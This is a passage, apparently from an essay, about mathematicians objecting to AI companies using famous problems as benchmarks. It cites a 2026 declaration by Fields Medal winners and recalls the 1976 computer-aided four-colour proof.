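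Yet in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration of September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

Mathematicians complained about unexplained computer results before deep learning. In 1976 a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map by working through well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians felt they had learned that the theorem was true but not why. They were still better off than a doctor given a network's unexplained reading of a scan. A proof is in a language that mathematicians use, so even when a network produces it, they can shorten it, look for its main idea and try that idea on other problems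 without seeing the network's weights.
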